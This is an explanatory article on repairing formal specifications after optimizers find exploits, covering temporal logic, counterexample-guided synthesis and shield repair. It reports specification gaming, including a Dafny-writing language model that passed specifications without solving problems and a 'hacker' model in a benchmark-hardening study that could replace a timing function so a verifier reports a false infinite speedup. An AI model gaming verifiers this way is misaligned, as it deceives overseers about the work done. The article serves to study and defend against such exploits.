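# Patching specifications from counterexamples, and the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem

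## What is a specification patch, and how does one round of patching go?

A specification patch is a change that designers make to a task's written statement after they find a behaviour that meets the statement but defeats its purpose. Engineers who train robots, game-playing programs and AI agents patch specifications routinely, because a program that searches for the best-scoring way to do a task often finds one that nobody had in mind. The patch rules out that behaviour, and the designers run the search again under the amended statement to see what it finds next.

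The *specification* is the written, machine-checkable statement of what counts as doing the task, such as a logical formula, a test program or a scoring rubric. The *intent* is what the specification's writers want done and are trying to express. The *optimizer* is the learner, planner or agent that looks for the best-scoring behaviour the specification allows. An *exploit* is a behaviour that satisfies the specification but violates the intent.

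In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face at moments when the arm was not touching the block. Instead of stacking the blocks, which is fairly hard, the arm flipped the red block over, which also raised its bottom face. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Each of these would be a *clause*, one of the conditions that a specification joins with "and". Adding a clause is the simplest kind of patch, but a patch can also be a penalty in the score or a change to a checking program. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification and not the learning algorithm, which worked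 properly. A worse algorithm might have missed the trick, so better optimizers can make a slightly wrong specification more troublesome.

Intent is harder to obtain than the other three because no file contains it. A central point of *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on specifications for machine-written code, is that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. One of its examples is a specification in Dafny, a programming language in which a tool proves that code meets the specification written beside it. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but it required only that every element of the result appear in both inputs, with no duplicates, so an empty result would pass even when the inputs share elements. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both inputs.

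Optimizers find gaps like this one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a language model that learned to write Dafny code by trial and error, with rewards from a proof tool. Some of its programs satisfied the formal specification without solving the problem. The researchers inspected only five logged prompts at each checkpoint, so we can't tell how often this happened.

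### The notation

The specifications in the example below are formulas of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events unfold over time. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal reasoning as a way to verify computer programs, and robotics researchers later adopted the notation. They often use a version for finite runs, for the reason given in *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024): a robot has to finish its task in finite time. A run is then a list of steps, and at each step every basic proposition ("the gripper is open", say) is either true or false. Four operators are enough here:

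- F p, "eventually p": p is true at some step of the run.
- G p, "always p": p is true at every step of the run.
- p ∧ q, "p and q": both hold.
- p → q, "p implies q": p is false, or q is true.

Such formulas can be short. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) writes the textbook control problem of balancing a pole on a cart as G up, and that of driving a car to a target as F goal.

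A run violates G(p → q) if and only if it contains a step at which p is true and q is false. A run in which p is never true therefore satisfies the formula, whatever else happens in it.

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) turned temporal logic formulas into rewards for a robot, presenting them as a better way to capture a designer's requirements and address exploits. A formula is unambiguous, but it doesn't include requirements the designer forgot. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much is left open by a specification that only requires a robot to reach its goal eventually. The researchers wrote ten temporal conditions for robot arms, such as "always, if the arm releases an object, the object eventually settles", and used software to turn each into a monitor that checks a run step by step. When they tested seven robot-control models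 on simulated household and tabletop tasks, runs that reached the goal still broke the conditions. On plating and serving tasks, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per occasion on which a condition applied, compared with about 0.06 for all runs. All of those successful runs would satisfy a specification that mentions only the final state.

### The loop

Patching repeats five steps.

1. **Search.** The optimizer looks for the best-scoring behaviour that the specification allows. Some teams also run an *adversary*, an automated search that looks only for exploits.
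2. **Judge.** The authors compare the behaviour with their intent. If it is an exploit, it becomes a *counterexample*: a reason to change the specification.
3. **Write a clause.** The authors add a condition that the exploit violates.
4. **Check the clause.** The new specification has to reject the exploit and still accept behaviour that the authors want. A patch that also forbids acceptable behaviour is an *over-restriction*.
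5. **Search again** under the new specification.

The scheme is based on counterexample-guided synthesis, a method for building programs from a fixed specification. People also followed a similar process by hand before anyone automated it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual cycle for designing reward functions, the formulas that score a learner during training. Designers propose a reward, train the learner, evaluate its behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. The joke name for this is "graduate student descent". Language models now do much of the proposing and revising.

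The judging step is where intent comes in, and an automated loop can easily leave intent out. Most of the automated methods in that paper judge a trained controller by a benchmark's own score, which is another specification. To check the scores, two of the researchers watched recordings. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two controllers by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These earned comparable rewards, so a loop that judged by score alone would have accepted all of these controllers.

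There were only two raters, and they agreed less about whether a behaviour was natural (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether it had completed the task (0.83), so judgements of intent are noisier than judgements of task success. On the humanoid, though, there was little doubt, since 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero. The patching loop relies on clear cases like this one. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) describes a method in which users mark unwanted runs during training and explain what was wrong with them. The method's premise is that people can often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can write down the right reward. For example, it is easier to see that a car is going too fast than to write a full reward function for driving.

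*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, uses *validation* to mean checking that a specification meets its users' needs, and lists adversarial testing of specifications among its open problems. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) built an adversarial patching loop in which language models perform every step. Their specification is a *verifier*, the program that checks an AI agent's work and awards the reward. One verifier timed graphics-processor code with an ordinary Python clock function. An agent could replace that function with one that always returns zero, and the verifier would then report an infinite speedup even though the code was no faster. A patch might check that the clock is intact, or move the timing into a separate process that the agent cannot modify.

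In each round of their loop, a "hacker" model gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task, and on later attempts it sees its earlier failures. If it succeeds, a "fixer" model judges the run, and either edits the verifier to reject the exploit or marks the run as an honest solution and leaves the verifier alone. Then a "solver" attempts the task honestly. Zhong and colleagues added the solver because nothing else would stop the fixer from tightening the verifier until honest work failed too. If the solver passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the system undoes the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure for the next round. The loop ends when three attacks in a row fail or when it reaches its limit, which was ten rounds per task in their experiments.

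### A parcel and a shelf

Take a robot that must put a parcel on a shelf. The authors' intent is that it should grip the parcel, carry it over and set it down. Let d stand for "the parcel is on the shelf". The authors write the specification

F d

and the optimizer picks, among all runs that satisfy it, the one with the fewest steps. Five behaviours are available.

| Behaviour | Steps | Satisfies F d | Intended |
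| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toss the parcel onto the shelf from a distance | 6 | yes | no |
| Drop it from above the shelf | 7 | yes | no |
| Push it along the floor and up a ramp without gripping it | 8 | yes | no |
| Grip it, let it slide low across a gap, grip it again and place it | 9 | yes | no |
| Carry it to the shelf and place it | 10 | yes | yes |

In the last behaviour the parcel settles slightly after the gripper lets go. The authors do not mind that.

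The intended behaviour is the longest of the five, and this is no accident of the numbers. Each shortcut saves steps by leaving out something that the authors care about and F d does not count: the carrying, the gentle lowering, the grip itself, or an unbroken hold from start to finish. (F d is lax in another way too. A parcel that lands on the shelf and then rolls off has still been there at some step. None of the five behaviours depends on this.)

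To write clauses the authors need to describe what happens along the way, and they have five more propositions for it, each true or false at every step:

- r: the gripper releases the parcel.
- s: the gripper is at the shelf, at whatever height.
- l: the gripper is low.
- h: the gripper is holding the parcel.
- m: the parcel is moving.

In the first round, the search returns the toss, since six steps is the minimum. Suppose the gripper closes on the parcel at step 2, opens at step 4 well short of the shelf, and the parcel lands at step 6. At step 6, d is true, so the run satisfies F d.

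The researchers then judge whether the behavior is an exploit, which they can't determine from the run alone because it depends on what they want. Some robots are supposed to throw. *TossingBot* (2019) describes an arm that throws objects into boxes beyond its reach, where throwing is the only way to succeed. In *Reinforcement Learning to improve delta robot throws for sorting scrap metal* (2024), the researchers want throws that are faster than ordinary pick-and-place, and they reward a successful throw with the time pick-and-place would have taken minus the time the throw took. A six-step toss would be a good result for them, but it is an exploit for the parcel robot because its designers want the parcel carried and set down.

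What they object to is that the gripper let go too early. They write

P1 = G(r → s)

or in words, "always, if the gripper releases the parcel, the gripper is at the shelf". The specification becomes F d ∧ G(r → s). Huang and colleagues have a close relative of this clause for cabinets and drawers: once an arm starts to place an object inside, it must not release the object until the object is inside.

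The next step is to check P1 on two runs, the toss and the carry. In the toss, r is true and s is false at step 4, so the implication fails and P1 rejects the run. In the carry, the gripper opens only at step 9, when it is at the shelf, so r and s are true together. At every other step r is false, and the implication holds by default. The parcel is on the shelf at the end, so the carry satisfies both clauses. Because P1 blocks the exploit and still allows the intended behaviour, the authors adopt it.

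Then the search starts again. P1 has removed some runs from the optimizer's list but left the ranking by number of steps unchanged, and nothing in that ranking favours the carry over the other remaining runs. For this reason, Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that the next find will probably be a close neighbour of the last one. This raises two questions about the parcel robot and any similar loop. Does the loop end with a specification whose shortest run is the one the authors meant, and how many runs they would have accepted does each clause also rule out?

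## How does the loop copy counterexample-guided synthesis, and where does the likeness end?

The changes allowed in each round determine whether a loop like this one ends and whether its last answer is right. Program synthesis researchers have studied both questions for a loop with a fixed specification, and the patching loop's structure comes from that loop.

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, searches for a program that meets a fixed specification. Solar-Lezama and co-authors introduced it in 2006. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) explains that in the original version, a programmer wrote a partial program, or "sketch", and supplied a reference program as the specification. The machine had to complete the sketch so that it behaved like the reference.

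### A small synthesis run

Counterexample-guided synthesis has two components. A *synthesizer* proposes a program that handles every input on a stored list. A *verifier* checks the program against the specification and, if it fails on some input, returns that input as a counterexample. The counterexample joins the list, so the next program has to handle it too. Both components are usually general-purpose logic solvers, but simpler ones are enough for a toy problem.

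Suppose the task is to return the larger of two whole numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 3. The specification requires the output to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The synthesizer may choose from five programs, which it tries in this order:

- A: return x
- B: return y
- C: return x + y
- D: if x < y return x, otherwise return y
- E: if x < y return y, otherwise return x

| Round | Proposal | Verifier's answer |
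| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | fails on (0, 1), where it returns 0 |
| 2 | B | fails on (1, 0), where it returns 0 |
| 3 | C | fails on (1, 1), where it returns 2 |
| 4 | E | no failing input |

The synthesizer never proposed D. That program also returns 0 on (0, 1), so the input that removed A had removed D as well.

This run had to end. Every failing input removes at least the program that the synthesizer has just proposed, and a removed program can't come back, because the list only grows. With five programs, one of them correct, there can be at most four failures. Jha and Seshia state the general version: if there are finitely many candidates, and every round brings an example that rules out at least one of them, the loop ends with the correct program. (If none of the candidates is correct, the synthesizer runs out of programs, which is also a definite answer.)

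The result is also certain, because the verifier checked E on all sixteen inputs, although the synthesizer had seen only three when it proposed E.

How soon the loop ends depends on which counterexamples come back. Here two inputs would have been enough, because only B and E give the right answer on (1, 2), and B fails on (2, 1). Jha and Seshia relate this to the *teaching dimension* of a set of candidates, which is the fewest examples that are enough to single out the hardest candidate to identify. When the specification allows only one correct program, no loop of this kind is guaranteed to finish with fewer examples than that. The teaching dimension can be as high as the number of candidates minus one, so in the worst case the loop has to eliminate the wrong programs one by one. Finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

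### Which counterexamples add power

The counting argument fails when there are infinitely many candidates, and most of Jha and Seshia's results concern that case. They number the behaviours and represent a program as the set of behaviours it allows, and the specification as a target set. In every round the learner receives a positive example, which is a behaviour from the target set. An oracle also checks the learner's candidate and, if it finds one, returns a counterexample, which is a behaviour that the candidate allows and the target does not. The learner succeeds if it settles on the right set after finitely many rounds, even if it doesn't recognise that the set is right.

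They compare four oracles, which differ in the counterexamples they return:

- *Arbitrary*: any behaviour that shows the candidate to be wrong.
- *Minimal*: the smallest such behaviour, in some fixed order.
- *Constant-bounded*: only behaviours below a fixed size. Some verification tools work like this, examining runs up to a set length and no further.
- *Positive-bounded*: only behaviours smaller than the largest positive example so far. Testers do something similar when they look for bugs by altering correct runs.

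Minimal counterexamples don't expand what a learner can eventually learn, because a learner given any counterexample can ask about each smaller behaviour in turn and find the smallest bad one. Jha and Seshia leave open whether minimal counterexamples help a learner learn faster.

Constant-bounded counterexamples are weaker than unrestricted ones. Jha and Seshia's example doesn't quite establish this, because a learner could identify every set in it from positive examples alone. A different example does establish it. Suppose the target is either "every number" or "every number except k", for some unknown k. An unrestricted oracle reveals k as soon as the learner proposes "every number". But if k is 5,000 and the oracle only looks below 1,000, it returns nothing, and the learner can't tell from any finite list of positive examples whether 5,000 is forbidden or just hasn't come up yet.

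How positive-bounded counterexamples compare with unrestricted ones depends on the learner's memory. If the learner can store only a limited amount, Jha and Seshia find that neither oracle is stronger overall. The positive-bounded oracle's one advantage is that a learner can use it to recover examples it has forgotten, because the oracle's answers depend on how large the earlier examples were. Jha and Seshia conclude that the positive-bounded oracle is strictly weaker when memory is unlimited, but this conclusion is less secure because their example has the same flaw as the one for constant bounds.

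The constant bound matters most to anyone searching for exploits. An adversary that examines only runs of up to twenty steps is a constant-bounded oracle, so it will not find a remaining exploit that takes thirty steps, however many rounds the loop runs.

### Editing the specification instead of the program

Suppose a synthesizer receives the parcel robot's first specification, F d, and takes the five behaviours as its candidates, shortest first. It proposes the toss. The verifier finds that the parcel is on the shelf at some step, so the loop stops after one round with an answer that is correct under F d. Patching begins when the people who wrote the specification look at that answer and reject it.

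| | Program synthesis | Specification patching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays fixed | the specification | the intent |
| Changes each round | the program | the specification |
| Counterexample | an input on which the program fails | a behaviour that passes and shouldn't |
| Who recognises it | a verifier, from the specification | a person, or a model standing in for one |
| What the round adds | the failing input itself | a clause that someone has to write |

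The two loops look more alike if the specification, rather than the program, is treated as the thing being synthesized. The target is then the set of runs that the authors would accept, which nobody has written down. The current specification is the candidate, an exploit is a run that the candidate allows but the target does not, and the runs that the authors want are the positive examples. In this view, patching is a case of CEGIS, and the guarantees of CEGIS would carry over if patching met the conditions that Jha and Seshia place on the oracle and the candidates, but it doesn't.

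One condition is soundness, which means the oracle has to answer every query correctly. In patching, the query is whether a particular run is acceptable, and a person answers it. People are less dependable than logic solvers. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, for instance, agreed only moderately about which behaviours were natural. If the person wrongly accepts an exploit, another search can return it and they can reconsider. But if they mistake an acceptable run for an exploit, the new clause excludes it, and later searches can't return it because they only return runs that the specification allows.

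Even with a perfect judge, a clause is riskier than a stored input. The synthesis problem already included (0, 1), so requiring the program to handle it can't exclude a correct program. But a clause covers more than the run that prompted it. G(r → s) rejects every run in which the gripper opens away from the shelf, including runs nobody has judged.

Termination is also no longer guaranteed. In the parcel example the loop ends after at most four patches, because there are four exploits and every successful patch removes at least one. But that limit holds only because the example has just five possible behaviours. A real arm can move a parcel in an unlimited number of ways, and infinitely many may remain even after a clause has removed infinitely many.

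The clauses may also be unable to express the intent. Jha and Seshia's learner succeeds only if the target is among its candidates. The parcel robot's authors have six propositions, and none records whether the parcel's contents are intact. If the authors care about that, they can keep adding clauses about height and grip, but each one will only approximate what they mean.

The last loss is certainty that the final answer is correct. Jha and Seshia distinguish two queries that a learner can make to an oracle. In reply to a *correctness query*, the oracle either confirms the candidate or returns a counterexample. In reply to a *counterexample query*, it returns a counterexample if it can find one, and otherwise the candidate may or may not be correct. The verifier that checked program E on all sixteen inputs answered a correctness query. Nobody can answer one about a patched specification,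 because that would mean comparing every run it allows with an intent that exists only in people's heads. A search for exploits can answer only a counterexample query, so finding none doesn't show that the specification matches the intent.

### Specifications that no controller can meet

Some programs edit a specification in response to counterexamples, some of them with little human help. Most of the research on them belongs to *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of controllers that must meet a specification whatever their environment does. Researchers treat the problem as a game in which, at every step, the environment sets some variables and the system sets the others. The specification has the form "assumptions → guarantees", which means that if the environment keeps the assumptions, the system must keep the guarantees.

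A specification is *realizable* if some controller can keep the guarantees against every environment that keeps the assumptions. This is stronger than satisfiability, which only requires that some run meet the formula. If a satisfiable specification is unrealizable, the environment has a *counterstrategy*, a way of playing that makes a guarantee fail whatever the system does.

Synthesis from arbitrary temporal logic formulas can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so researchers often use a fragment called GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), which solvers handle in polynomial time. Its assumptions and guarantees can be conditions on the first step, rules that relate a step to the next one, or fairness conditions. The rules use the operator X, which means "at the next step". Fairness conditions have the form GF p, "p is true infinitely often", which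 makes sense because the runs in this game never end. The examples below also use ¬p for "not p" and p ∨ q for "p or q".

Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, repair unrealizable specifications by adding assumptions. They illustrate the method with a small protocol, in which the environment can send a request or a clear signal and the system can grant access and mark the data as valid. There are four guarantees and, to begin with, no assumptions:

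- G(request → X F grant): every request gets a grant at some later step.
- G((clear ∨ grant) → X ¬grant): after a clear or a grant, there is no grant at the next step.
- G(clear → ¬valid): while clear is on, valid is off.
- GF(grant ∧ valid): grant and valid are on together infinitely often.

The environment can defeat any controller by keeping request and clear on forever. This forces valid to stay off, so the last guarantee fails. Alur and colleagues take this counterstrategy from an existing tool and treat it as a graph of states. Their algorithm finds statements that are true on every run through the graph and negates them to get candidate assumptions. In this counterstrategy request eventually stays on, so one negation is GF ¬request, "request is off infinitely often". An environment that satisfies this assumption can't use the counterstrategy.

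That turns out not to be enough. The tool returns a new counterstrategy, in which the environment keeps clear on and switches request on and off. The algorithm processes it in the same way and adds further assumptions, and several combinations then make the specification realizable. One of them is

G(¬request ∨ ¬clear) ∧ G(request ∨ ¬clear).

The first half forbids clear while request is on and the second half forbids it while request is off, so together they mean that the environment never uses clear at all. Another combination is

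GF ¬request ∧ G(¬clear ∨ request) ∧ G(¬request → X ¬clear).

It restricts the environment less. Request must be off infinitely often, and whenever request is off, clear must be off at that step and the next. Each time, the system can keep grant off at the first step and switch grant and valid on together at the second, which is enough to satisfy the last guarantee. The environment can still turn clear on at other times.

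Alur and colleagues note that the combination of assumptions that bans the clear signal may not fit the design intent. It looks a lot like an exploit, because the search made the specification realizable by removing a signal that the protocol was supposed to handle. The algorithm does screen out the crudest answer of this sort, an assumption that contradicts the existing ones. No environment could satisfy contradictory assumptions, so any controller would meet the specification trivially. A person has to choose among the remaining candidates, or the search takes the first one that works.

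In case studies by Alur and colleagues, the algorithm proposed the sensible repair along with others. For a lift serving three floors, the designer adds a guarantee that the lift visits every floor infinitely often. The lift may go up only when someone has pressed a button, so the guarantee fails if nobody presses one. The algorithm offers two repairs, which assume either that someone presses a button infinitely often or that someone presses a button immediately after every step without a request. Alur and colleagues find the first more reasonable, but the logic gives no reason to prefer it.

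The other case study is a better test because the right answer was known. They took a published specification for a bus, the shared channel that the parts of a chip use to communicate, and deleted the assumption that the bus becomes ready infinitely often. Their algorithm recovered the assumption after processing one counterstrategy and generating five candidates. It also proposed a repair under which one device never requests the bus after the first step. That repair is formally as good as the deleted assumption but would be useless to a chip designer.

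The method is sound but not complete. Any repair it returns makes the specification realizable, but it searches only to a depth the user sets and may miss a repair that exists.

### Cutting back the added assumptions

Conditions added round by round can become unnecessary. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) show this in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, using a version of the same protocol that already assumes GF ¬request. An existing method first adds GF ¬clear, "clear is off infinitely often". The environment can still win by sending clear after every step at which valid was off, so the method adds G(¬valid → X ¬clear), which forbids this and makes the specification realizable. The second condition would have been enough alone, but the method never tries it without the first because it only adds conditions.

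To fix this, their algorithm keeps every counterstrategy seen so far and records which assumptions eliminate it. An assumption is redundant if another assumption eliminates every counterstrategy the first one does. Whenever the algorithm adds an assumption, it deletes any that have become redundant. In the protocol, G(¬valid → X ¬clear) eliminates both counterstrategies, so the algorithm deletes GF ¬clear.

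A search that only adds assumptions must terminate, because there are finitely many logically different conditions and each step tightens the constraints on the environment until they either suffice or contradict each other. Once the search can also delete assumptions, it may return to a set it has already tried and loop. The search should not rule out every set it has tried, because a set may become useful later in combination with counterstrategies that the search had not seen the first time. Cavezza and colleagues therefore skip a set only if the search has already tried it with the same counterstrategies.

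Both searches ran for 24 hours on each of six specifications, covering three versions of a bus protocol and three small robots. For a robot that sorts Lego pieces by colour, the search that only adds assumptions found 28 repairs, each with three to six assumptions. The search that can also delete assumptions found 22 repairs, each with a single assumption. Of the first 28 repairs, 26 already contained one of these single assumptions, so at least two of the other assumptions in each were unnecessary.

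Shorter repairs sometimes take longer to find. On the largest bus protocol, the search with deletion found no repairs in 24 hours, while the search without it found ten. A hybrid that explored both kinds of candidate found three, one of which was contained in each of the ten.

The record-keeping in counterexample-guided synthesis would carry over to patching with little change. A team that stores every exploit it finds can check whether a new clause also blocks the old ones, then remove any clause that is no longer needed to block them. But the team can't tell from the stored exploits whether a removed clause was also blocking one that nobody has found.

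### Requirements fitted to a model

*Requirement mining* derives a formula from a system's behaviour. Jin, Donzé, Deshmukh and Seshia (2013) adapted the CEGIS loop to it in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* to help engineers who have a working model of a controller but no precise statement of what it does. The engineers begin with a template that lacks a number, such as "the engine speed always stays below *a*".

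Suppose three simulated runs peak at 4,100, 4,300 and 4,450 revolutions per minute. The mining program sets the limit *a* just above 4,450. A program called a *falsifier* then searches the model for a run that breaks the requirement. If it finds one that peaks at 4,700, the mining program adds that run to the other three and raises *a*. The loop stops when the falsifier finds no more such runs.

Jha and Seshia use this work as an example of a loop without a full verifier. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a model always meets a requirement. Any counterexample the falsifier finds is real, but the requirement may still be false if it finds none. The same is true of an adversary that looks for exploits.

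Mining and patching respond to counterexamples in opposite ways, though. Mining treats the model's behavior as correct, so it loosens the requirement when a run breaks it. If the engine reaches 4,700 because of a bug in the controller, the mined requirement will allow for the bug, and an engineer has to notice that the number is suspicious. Patching treats the intent as correct, so a counterexample tightens the formula.

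### Repairing a shield while the agent runs

Researchers have also put specification repair inside a running system. A *shield* is a program that watches the actions a learning agent proposes and replaces those that would break a specification. Its guarantees lapse when its assumptions about the environment fail. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that changes its specification when this happens.

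The main example is a pump in a mine. One guarantee requires the pump to run after the water rises too high. Another requires it to stay off after methane appears, since pumping could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, and without that assumption the two guarantees conflict.

A monitor checks every step against the assumptions. When high water and methane do occur together, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification in stages:

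1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. Here it drops the assumption that the two never coincide.
2. A GR(1) solver checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. Here they aren't.
3. The solver produces a counterstrategy, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees. The pump now has to run after high water only if there is no methane.
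4. The solver builds a new shield from the result.

Georgescu and colleagues prove this procedure sound, meaning that the repaired specification is realizable, its assumptions admit the run that caused the problem, and neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stronger than before. The theorem doesn't determine which guarantee to weaken, and relaxing the methane rule would also have removed the conflict. They relax the water rule on the premise that pumping after methane is highly dangerous, which is knowledge about mines that the formulas don't contain.

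Agents trained in a simulated mine where the assumption held and were tested in one where it could fail. The reward penalizes electricity use, switching and high water, so it is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. Success is the share of test runs that satisfy the repaired guarantees.

| Controller | Reward in testing | Success in testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0.00 |
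| Learning agent, fixed shield from the original specification | −747 | 0.00 |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 1.00 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 1.00 |

The fixed shield enforces both original guarantees where it can and lets the agent's action through where the two guarantees conflict. Both shielded agents had a perfect success rate in training, so the difference between them arose when the assumption failed. The adaptive shield also intervened less often, in 19% of steps compared with 40%. Two standard methods that train agents to respect constraints without a shield also succeeded in training, but they succeeded in only 1% of test runs.

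The success column measures compliance with the repaired rule. The original rule had to change in some way, since no controller could have kept its guarantees when high water and methane were both present. But the score of 1.00 shows only that the shield enforces the new rule, not whether the mine's operators would have chosen it.

This gap is wider in the second experiment, which uses the Atari game Seaquest. The agent steers a submarine, and the specification requires it never to run out of oxygen and to reach divers at various depths. In testing, oxygen runs down twice as fast once the supply has fallen to 48 of 64 units, which violates the assumption. The repair keeps the oxygen rule but drops the assumption. It also drops the guarantees about divers in two of the depth zones, because some dives are no longer safe.

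The adaptive shield then succeeded in every test run, as did a fixed shield built in advance from the repaired specification. The two fixed shields that relied on the original oxygen assumption succeeded in almost none. Georgescu and colleagues count only the oxygen rule as success in this game, because a shield can't enforce a promise to reach a diver eventually, so losing two of the diver guarantees doesn't affect the success rate. The loss may have contributed to the drop in reward, from about 225 in training to 59 in testing, but the researchers attribute it to harder conditions and to agents that had trained under the old ones.

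### A defect that no solver can find

All of these repairs begin with a conflict that a program can detect because both sides are in a form it can read. A GR(1) solver finds that a specification is unrealizable and produces a counterstrategy as proof. A falsifier compares a run with a mined requirement, and the mine's monitor compares the state of the water and methane with an assumption.

The parcel robot's specification has no such conflict. F d is satisfiable, since five behaviours satisfy it, and realizable, since the robot can put the parcel on the shelf. A monitor that checks the toss against F d correctly passes the run. The toss conflicts only with the authors' intent, and no program can detect that conflict from the formula and the run alone.

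The people writing the specification could write a second one, such as a list of conditions on how a parcel should travel, and have the machine flag any run that passes one and fails the other. This would catch the toss if the second specification mentions the grip, but a requirement they forgot in both would produce no disagreement. Zhong and colleagues' loop instead has a language model judge each successful attack. The other methods use a proof at this step, and the model's judgement can be wrong.

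The repairs also differ from patches in their effect, because extra assumptions and weaker guarantees make a specification easier for the system to meet, while a patch makes it harder. A long series of patches can therefore make the specification unrealizable, which is the defect GR(1) tools look for. If the clauses together leave the robot no way to deliver the parcel, a solver will detect this and can identify the conflict. But the solver will report no problem if they exclude a hundred good ways and leave one awkward one, because the specification is still realizable.

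## How is an observed exploit turned into a new clause?

In the parcel robot example, the toss led directly to the clause G(r → s), but many other clauses would also have rejected it. Choosing one meant deciding how much else to forbid, and whether to ban the toss outright or only penalize it. Someone then had to write the formula and check it.

### How much to forbid

The narrowest clause lists the values of all six propositions at each of the toss's six steps and forbids only that exact combination. This puts almost no legitimate behaviour at risk, but it also barely hinders a search. A robot that holds the parcel for one more step before throwing it produces a different list of values and passes. In program synthesis, by contrast, one stored input can eliminate several wrong programs.

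G(r → s) forbids every throw from a distance, early or late. The clause depends on a guess about what the toss has in common with other runs that the authors would reject, and the guess can be wrong. A robot that sets the parcel down halfway, takes a better grip and carries on also opens its gripper away from the shelf, so the clause forbids that run too, although nobody has asked the authors whether they object to it.

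If they dislike the toss only because a thrown parcel lands hard, they could forbid the harm itself. They would need a new proposition b, "the parcel takes a hard knock", a sensor to measure it, and the clause G ¬b. This clause would also catch hard landings from causes nobody has thought of, and it would allow the regrip. It would allow a gentle throw too, which is fine if they worry only about breakages, but not if they also don't want parcels flying across a room where people work. They therefore have to know what they disliked about the toss before they can write this clause.

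They could also rewrite the goal. F(d ∧ h) requires the parcel to be on the shelf at some step while the gripper is still holding it. The carry satisfies this, because the gripper lowers the parcel onto the shelf before it opens. The toss, the drop from above and the push up the ramp don't, so one change rules out three exploits. The new goal has gaps too, since a robot could toss the parcel and then close its gripper on it where it landed. A rewritten goal may also allow behaviour that the old one excluded. Adding a clause can't do this, because a run still has to satisfy all the existing clauses.

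### A hard clause or a penalty

A hard clause removes the offending runs from consideration. A penalty leaves them in and makes them cost more. The parcel robot ranks runs by their number of steps, so its authors can express a penalty in steps too. The toss takes 6 steps and the carry takes 10. With a penalty of 3, the toss costs 9 and still beats the carry. A penalty of 4 produces a tie, and a penalty of 5 puts the carry ahead. In general, if c(e) is the cost of the exploit and c(g) the cost of the intended run, a penalty λ puts the intended run ahead only if

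λ > c(g) − c(e).

The right-hand side depends on the situation. Suppose a more distant shelf takes 30 steps to reach by carrying and 8 by tossing. Tossing now saves 22 steps, so a penalty of 5 doesn't change which run wins. A penalty set after seeing one exploit is based on the exploit's advantage in one layout, and the optimizer may later find a layout or a variant in which the advantage is larger. A hard clause avoids this problem because it acts like an infinite penalty.

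Penalties are better when the rule has exceptions that the designers can't list. If someone steps in front of the arm, the robot may have to put the parcel down at once. Under G(r → s) that run has failed whatever the robot does next, so the robot has no incentive to recover carefully. Under a penalty the run is scored as if it took 5 more steps, so it is still worthwhile to pick the parcel up again and finish the job. A moderate penalty also limits the damage from a badly chosen clause, since it discourages acceptable behaviour but doesn't forbid it.

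Some systems combine pass/fail tests with graded rubrics. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds both kinds of check for office work done by AI agents. In its running example, a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92% although the source rows give 78%, and a test catches the error by recomputing the figure. To choose between a plain first attempt and later candidates, the system has a panel of language models rank them, but a candidate can't replace the plain attempt if it fails any test the plain attempt passes. Better presentation therefore can't make up for a newly introduced error. Where both attempts fail the same test, this rule doesn't apply and the ranking decides.

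### Who writes the clause

Traditionally, someone who knows temporal logic writes the clause, and people tend to write the same few kinds. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) catalogues these patterns. Each pattern is a type of condition, such as absence (something never happens), universality (something always holds), precedence (one thing happens only after another) or response (one thing always leads to another). The person writing the clause combines the pattern with a scope, the part of the run to which it applies: the whole run, the part before or after some event, or the stretches between two events. Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and matched 511 of them (92%) to a pattern. Response, universality and absence accounted for 80%. They did the matching by hand, and more than half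 of the specifications came from themselves, their collaborators or their students, but the same three patterns were also the most common in the rest.

G(r → s) is the universality pattern applied to the whole run. The authors might just as easily have thought of the rule as "no release between picking up the parcel and reaching the shelf", which is an absence pattern with a "between" scope. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference page for the catalogue, has a ready-made formula for it:

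G((h ∧ ¬s ∧ F s) → (¬r U s)).

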